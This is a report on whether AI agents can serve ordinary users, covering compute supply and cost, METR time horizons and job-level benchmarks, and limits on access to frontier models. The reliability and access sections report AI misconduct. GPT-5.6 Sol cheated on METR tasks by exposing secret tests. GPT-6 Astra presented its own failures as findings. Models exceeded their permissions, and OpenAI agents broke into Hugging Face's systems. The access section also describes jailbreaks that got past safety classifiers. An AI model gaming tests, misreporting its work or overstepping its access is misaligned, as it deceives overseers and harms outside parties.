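The actual supply will be smaller, since developers also need chips for training and experiments, and shipped chips may sit unused for months before a data centre is ready for them. Li and Bye consider a case in which only 20% of the computing serves paying customers. That would leave 7 to 34 million frontier agents, or 1 to 6 minutes of agent time per person a day.

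### An earlier estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks its models could already do. The 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Epoch AI first estimated in two ways how many tokens GPT-5 produced a day. OpenAI seemed to have the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second estimate started from the messages ChatGPT sent, about 4 billion a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for software developers who use the model directly, the total was 20 trillion tokens. Epoch combined the two estimates into a single figure of 19 trillion tokens a day.

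It was harder to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what took a person an hour. At that rate, a working day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output would equal that of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated 7 million workers.

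Estimates based on the brain's computation give a much smaller number. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each worker, OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day could support only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI called this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures give a factor of about 70. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would allow between about 12 million workers at the low end and 1,200 at the high end.

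The token method is the better guide to existing models because it is based on how they work. GPT-5 needs about 10¹² to 5 × 10¹² FLOP per second to produce tokens as fast as a person thinks, hundreds of times less than the brain figure of 10¹⁵. But the token method covers only tasks the model can complete. The brain figure would be more useful for an AGI system that had to do as much computing as a person's brain.

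### Whose chips to count

Forecasts of the number of early AGIs often count only the chips that trained the system. Davidson did this for GPT-4, assuming that training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At 10¹² FLOP per token, those chips could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

The same method gives much larger numbers for the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. Over 100 days, that run would need chips that do 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per second. Those chips could run 23 million systems at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, or 2.3 billion at the 10¹³ assumed above. If the first AGI had to produce 1,000 times as many tokens as a person to do the same work, the 2.3 billion systems would do the work of 2.3 million people.

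The developer may be unable to get many more chips at first, which is one reason to count only those it already has. Its rivals want the chips too, and cloud companies have already promised much of their capacity to other customers. A government might also forbid the developer from running such a system on machines that outsiders control.

But a company whose AGI can do almost any remote job could turn extra computing power into revenue. It could outbid other customers for rented chips and use the profit to rent more. If two companies had such systems, they would bid against each other, and most of the chips would end up running AGI whichever company won. The same would happen if someone stole the model or published an equally capable one.

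This objection is persuasive for any period longer than the first few months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from cloud companies. Epoch AI has also found that much of the world's AI computing is outside the leading laboratories, so these laboratories have room to expand. Expansion still takes time, because customers have to decide to buy the new service and existing contracts have to expire.

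The training run is also a poor guide to how many chips a developer has. At four copies per chip, the chips used for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run could run about 120,000 copies, while OpenAI's chips, equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, could run nearly 7 million. The developer's whole fleet is therefore a better starting point for estimating the number of copies in the first months. After that, the chips available to rent matter more.

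### What capacity costs and how fast it grows

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. It puts the total at $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital and with construction and hardware costs spread over the useful lives of the buildings and equipment. If the centre ran a million agents around the clock, each would cost $8,500 a year, or just under a dollar an hour.

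That price depends more on how long the chips last than on electricity. The total yearly cost would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. Once the centre is built, leaving it idle saves at most the $0.9 billion in operating costs, or about 10 cents per agent-hour. An owner with too few customers would therefore do better to cut prices steeply than to switch off the chips.

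Memory accounted for 63% of AI chip component costs in Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, up from 52% in early 2024. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory supply by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so AI companies cannot get much more by outbidding other industries and need memory makers to produce more.

But capacity is growing quickly. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure also reflects memory and the connections between chips. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the sevenfold rise needed to serve every ChatGPT user as a power user would take about 15 months.

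But growth in computing power may slow. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Unless sales start growing faster, growth in the total will eventually fall to about that rate.

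Demand may be growing faster than either. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens customers want was rising about tenfold a year, while the number chips could produce with a model of fixed size was rising 3.4-fold. It also estimated that if every programmer who uses AI daily used it as much as employees at Meta or Apple do, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what the GB200 and GB300 chips in the table could produce with the longest inputs.

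By October there was also concern that demand would be too low for the available computing. Li and Bye calculated that if a fifth of the computing served paying customers at current prices, developers would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even fivefold annual growth would bring the leading developers' revenue to only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Customers will have to spend much more than that trend implies, prices will fall, or some of the chips will be underused.

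The two estimates cover different periods, so a shortage in 2026 could turn into a surplus once the new chips are running. Until then, ordinary users are more likely to get a smaller model than no model. Epoch AI expects companies to keep the largest models for work such as programming, where customers will pay a high price per token. It expects everyone else to use cheaper models that soon match the largest ones.

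## Whether the systems can do ordinary jobs reliably

Employers have little use for cheap, plentiful AI if they cannot depend on its work. The best-known evidence on reliability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Time horizons have grown very fast, but most of the tasks are software problems that a computer can grade automatically. In tests closer to paid work, models usually fail to produce work that an employer or client would accept.

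### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method, METR paid them extra for speed or success and counted them as failing if they had not finished after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, METR counts it as a four-hour task. If METR has no reliable times, an expert or researcher estimates the length.

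The agent then attempts each task several times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains how a curve turns these attempts into a horizon. In a slightly simplified form, the chance that the agent completes a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. METR fits *h* and β to the agent's results, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

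By this method, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) had one of 50 minutes. Newer models then began to exceed what the tasks could measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were still unreliable. In March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its analysis, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

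In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best public models reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year because

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an analysis from early 2026, found the same pace on the older tasks, up from about threefold a year before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing power. The November figure shows no slowdown yet. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours. By March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this already looked much too conservative.

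### How far to trust the numbers

The growth rate is more certain than any particular horizon. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail.

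Longer tasks make this problem worse. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human times in METR's new collection are estimates. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that measuring such times instead, with two people doing each of 50 tasks at 32 hours a task, would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than $1 million.

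The same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the recent growth in the length of tasks AI can complete more impressive than the same proportional growth at shorter lengths.

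Cheating is a newer difficulty. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. An employer would have the same problem with an agent that made the tests pass without doing the work.

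### What half the time means for an employer

A system with a 50% success rate can still be consistent on individual tasks. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned which jobs belonged in the first group could hand those over with some confidence, but nobody knows beforehand which group a new job belongs in.

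Horizons at 80% success are much shorter. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and those for Opus 4.6 are from METR's later analysis.

| Model | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | About 1 hour |

Most employers would want more than 80%. A payroll clerk who got one payslip in five wrong would not keep the job. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate *p*:

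*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

The two figures for Opus 4.6 imply that β is about 0.56. On that curve, the model's horizon is about 14 minutes for 90% success, four minutes for 95% and 11 seconds for 99%.

The last of these is hard to believe. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the formula for the curve can only account for those failures by making success fall slowly across all task lengths. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The ratio between them fell from about 12 to about four. METR publishes no 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

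The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons gives a rough idea of how long an employer has to wait for a more reliable model. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates. If both double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon will reach the current 50% horizon in about seven months if the gap is fourfold, and in about 13 months if it is twelvefold. So if a model can do a task half the time, a later model should be able to do it 80% of the time within roughly a year. Payroll needs higher reliability than that, which will take longer, but these figures can't show how much longer.

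### From set tasks to real assignments

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while most office work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten habits and other people. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when a person judges the whole piece of work than when automatic tests do.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks among real assignments from its own staff. That rate puts their 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, at around two and a half hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours.

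Ramez Naam, an author and investor, argues that the gap is much larger at 80% success. According to Faisal, Naam estimated that the 80% horizon on real work was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

Those ratios probably exaggerate the disagreement with METR. Naam predicted these models' horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using METR's own measurements. For the best models on 1 September, this method gives 26.7 hours at 80% success, while METR's November result was about the same length at only 50%. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would lower any agent's success rate. If METR's 50% horizon is still four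 to twelve times its 80% horizon, 27 hours at 50% corresponds to between two and seven hours at 80%. But even two hours is more than seven times OpenAI's 16 minutes, so Naam is right that the chart is a poor guide to real work.

METR's November study also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. METR has only a few such tasks, so it cannot measure a growth rate for judgement as it can for software.

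### Tests of whole jobs

Epoch AI's automation reports apply the standards of one real employer. The 11 tasks come from its staff's regular work and range from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the scoring rubric, a list of what Epoch AI would expect from an employee. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric on average. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

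The models often made mistakes in the important part of a job, even when they did the easy parts well. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to copy but still put too much information in its chart, while a human designer made a simple one. Models also suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

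In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November. None met the standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two newer models, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. In February, one of its researchers tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them.

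The Remote Labor Index tests a much wider range of work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The automation rate is the share of projects where people judge that a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the latest results, from July 2026.

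| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent when the index began | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

With 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable 5's result is about five percentage points, so the rise from 2.5% is far too large to be chance. But some of the rise comes from better test conditions. Each agent now gets a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours to work, and a second agent that criticises its work until it improves. The Center for AI Safety allowed $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two new models.

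Most of the work still falls short in ways a client would notice. One customer wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone looked carelessly made. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of the finished room, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no surface textures. According to figures quoted in a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6% of the index's failures involved work below professional standard, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files.

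The faked picture also shows why checking is difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% when people judged them, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. Judging the work properly requires the same professional software that agents find difficult to use, so a firm can't yet replace paid human checkers with another AI.

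Other tests use realistic tasks that no client is paying for. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate ordinary computer programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI recommends the new model for jobs such as filling in forms and updating customer records, but the model still fails more than a quarter of the test tasks.

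OpenAI also used Agents' Last Exam, which tries to cover many kinds of professional work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object that such broad tests choose subjects by each industry's share of the economy or by O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, although AI's effects are concentrated in a few valuable fields. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the most expensive models, but it is less useful for judging civilian readiness because many ordinary people work in the industries it leaves out. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx but did poorly at software engineering, so a high overall score is weak evidence that a model can do any particular job.

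### Getting it right every time

An employee who can do a simple task once can normally do it again. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested whether AI models are as consistent. They collected 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the average for those five fell to 86%.

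The drop is about what occasional slips would produce. A model with a 97% chance of being right each time has a 0.97⁵, or about 86%, chance of being right five times in a row. Such slips are hard for an employer to guard against because a trial run may not reveal them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. Reading a scanned form or a floor plan may therefore remain a weak point even for a model that can prove theorems.

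Employers also need an agent to stay within its instructions. OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra, released the same year, never did. But a score of zero on one test does not rule out rare lapses, which matter more when millions of people use the same system.

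### Physical work

Many ordinary jobs require hands, and robots have had their best results in this work on narrow tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) described a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Google DeepMind called it a proof of concept. If the 96% applies to each part, a robot that packs one part a minute would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when the robot drops or misplaces a part. The robot loses only a few seconds if it notices and tries again, but if a person has to step in each time, someone has to stay close by.

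General-purpose language models can also control robots, though less well. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The simulation had no worn joints, poor lighting or people in the way, so the model would probably do worse with a real robot.

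The two results can't be compared directly, because one robot did a repetitive job with models built for robotics and the other did varied tasks with a model built mainly for other purposes. Together they suggest that factories and warehouses, which can arrange the work to suit the machine, will be able to use such robots well before households can.

### Why the measures disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Epoch AI's 65% is the share of requirements met, while the Remote Labor Index counts only whole projects. Suppose a job has ten requirements and the client insists on all of them. If success on each one is independent of the others, the model's chance of completing the job is as follows.

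| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model can therefore meet two-thirds of the requirements and still finish almost no tasks. In practice, models tend to fail the same hard requirements each time, so the requirements are not independent. For this reason, Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job.

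The time a task takes a person is also a weaker guide to whether AI can do it outside software. In the Remote Labor Index, agents did at least as well on projects that had taken people a long time as on short ones. They could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A time horizon of 27 hours therefore does not mean that AI can do half of all jobs that take a person 27 hours.

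How easily a computer can check the answer seems to matter more. Developers use reinforcement learning most effectively where software can score each attempt. It is harder to score whether a chart is clear or a ring is tasteful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that other work may not have sped up similarly. A win in a game is also easy to recognise. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models took only six months to go from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

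Progress is visible on nearly all the measures that have been repeated, though at different speeds.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at 50% success | About 1 hour (March 2025) | Up to 27 hours (November 2026) |
| Research tasks of two to four hours at OpenAI | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (late 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
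| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Designing useful tests of AI | "Clearly below the bar" (late 2025) | "Borderline above the bar" (late 2026) |

These rates cannot be ranked directly, because a time horizon has no upper limit, while a percentage cannot exceed 100. The Remote Labor Index result is for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic has since replaced twice, so the result probably understates what the best models could do in December.

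In the table of ten requirements, most of a model's work still needs repair while its success rate on each requirement climbs from 65% to 90%, so a manager may see little reason to use it unattended. When that rate goes from 90% to 99%, the share of jobs the model completes rises from about a third to nine-tenths. Because each task has its own requirements, an office is likely to hand over one task at a time, as Epoch AI did with its charts, and keep people on the rest.

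## Whether the public is allowed to use them

A capable, fairly priced system can still be off limits to most people. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model starts at $40 per million output tokens, less than the $50 OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Astra at launch. But Anthropic sells it only to security teams and life scientists it has vetted.

Developers hold such models back because the abilities that make them useful also help attackers. To make a browser safer, an engineer has to find the same flaws in its code that a criminal would use to break in. Similarly, knowing how to design a drug can help somebody design a poison. Developers can't easily leave out the dangerous abilities, because a model that programs very well will also be good at finding mistakes in other people's code.

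### Four degrees of access

A developer has the most control over a model that only its own staff use, but such a model can still harm outsiders. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had neither released nor named. OpenAI has since deactivated the unnamed model.

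The next step is to sell to vetted customers. Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Mythos to find flaws in their own software, and later added programmes that security teams and life scientists can apply to join. OpenAI's equivalent for security work is Daybreak.

A general release with filters reaches far more people. Anthropic releases its Mythos models to the public this way, under the name Fable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Because users sometimes find a "jailbreak", a form of words that gets past the safeguards, Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless too. A small jailbreak then gets answers only to those requests, not to more dangerous ones.

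Because attacks are rare, this margin mostly blocks harmless requests from ordinary users. If one request in 10,000 is an attack and the filter wrongly stops 1% of harmless requests, it stops about 100 harmless requests for every attack.

Outside the blocked subjects, the filters seem to reduce performance only slightly. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific computing, while Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.2, with its safeguards on, scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, the test of freelance projects on which Fable 5 had scored 15.8% in July. The filters therefore limit designers and accountants much less than they limit security researchers.

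Open weights give the public the most freedom and the developer the least control. A company can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads it can train it to stop refusing. The company also can't cut off someone who misuses the model, because there is no account to suspend.

### How long the public waited for Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to about 50 organisations. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, for a model it was not selling. By 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Fortune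 (2026) reported that Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the firms with access that month.

The public got access to Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days after the first partners got Mythos Preview, but lost it three days later. The US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get the model to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. The government then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

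Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later found that several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026) reports that dozens of cybersecurity leaders also questioned the government's concerns.

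Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 from 26 June, before the public regained Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding more often. Even general release does not guarantee steady access, since a firm that had built its work around Fable 5 would have had to manage without it for almost three weeks.

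The public waited longer to get Mythos's hacking ability without enforceable filters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that roughly matched Mythos 5 in the British tests, came out on 4 November, 211 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which was somewhat weaker than Mythos 5. This wait of about seven months is an upper limit, because a public model with looser filters may have offered similar ability earlier. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months.

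### How OpenAI released a "Critical" model

The "Critical" rating describes what a model could do without safeguards. OpenAI decides whether to release a model by judging how much risk remains with safeguards in place, so a Critical model can still be sold to the public.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach the threshold. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, and it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules. Experts then watched Astra turn unknown flaws in a well-protected browser into an attack that took effect when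 the browser opened a file.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September and described the safeguards. On a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If ten different attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, the chance that at least one would work is

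1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that can block a request even if the model would have answered it. It also applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky, and monitors the model's reasoning and actions for anything unauthorized.

The public version of Astra can review code for security problems and write patches, but it will not write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to loosen this limit for approved defenders through Daybreak. The company also warned that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through a developer's own software stops, so a false alarm can cause an unattended agent to fail.

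A limited set of organisations got access to Astra on 3 September, and WBAP's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026) described its arrival in ChatGPT five days later. The table compares the recent delays that outsiders can date.

| What the public waited for | Wait began | Public access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-level model with filters | 7 April, first Mythos partners | 9 June, Fable 5 | 63 days |
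| Return of Fable 5 | 12 June, export controls | 1 July | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, preview for partners | 9 July | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August, warning about its rating | About 8 September | About 32 days |
| Mythos-level hacking ability with open weights | 7 April, first Mythos partners | 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 days |

These dates leave out the time a developer's staff spent with a model before its announcement. They also don't show how much of Astra's delay went beyond the weeks OpenAI would have needed to prepare a launch anyway.

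### The models that Anthropic has kept

Anthropic's loss curve gives a rough idea of how far the public is behind the company's staff. The strongest internal model has a loss 0.012 lower than Fable 5.2's. Between April and November the loss of Anthropic's best released or partly released model fell by about 0.0019 a month. At that rate the public would need

0.012 / 0.0019 ≈ 6 months

to catch up with the internal model. If the internal model itself marks the current pace, the gap is closer to three and a half months. Both figures are rough.

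The gap may now grow. Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The public can still use the models already released, including Fable 5.2. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, writes that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

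The pause on release is separate from the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run, which also slows progress inside the company. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into better models. The release pause depends on the filters, so unless they improve quickly, Anthropic's researchers could have the help of a new model well before its customers do. The company may also have commercial reasons to keep the model to itself.

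### What governments can stop

The Fable 5 order showed that the US government can already block access to an American model, although it used a tool meant to control what foreigners get. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Under a similar order, a company with such controls might keep serving Americans and cut off only foreigners.

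President Trump's executive order of 2 June, signed ten days before the export controls, invites developers to let the government test their most capable models against classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency (NSA) administers. Participation is voluntary, and Alston & Bird point out that the order expressly disclaims any power to create a licensing scheme for AI models. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A draft in May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

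A voluntary request can still delay a release. Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and first released the model to about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reports that the government approved them one at a time. The Commerce Department then cleared the wider release.

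The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is voluntary too. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor may find a reason for a company to delay a release, but these commitments do not require government approval.

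State laws mostly require large developers to disclose information. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the laws in New York, California and Illinois. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares the main federal bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Can it delay a release? |
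|---|---|---|
| Export controls | In force | Yes, at once |
| Executive order of 2 June | In force, voluntary | Only if the developer agrees |
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Not directly; it covers safety teams and audits |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not directly; developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not directly; similar disclosure, with reports within 72 hours |
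| Illinois' SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Not directly; similar disclosure, with yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | Yes; an advanced model would need approval |
| FRONTIER Act and SAFE AI Act | Proposed in Congress | Yes; the government could block a dangerous model |

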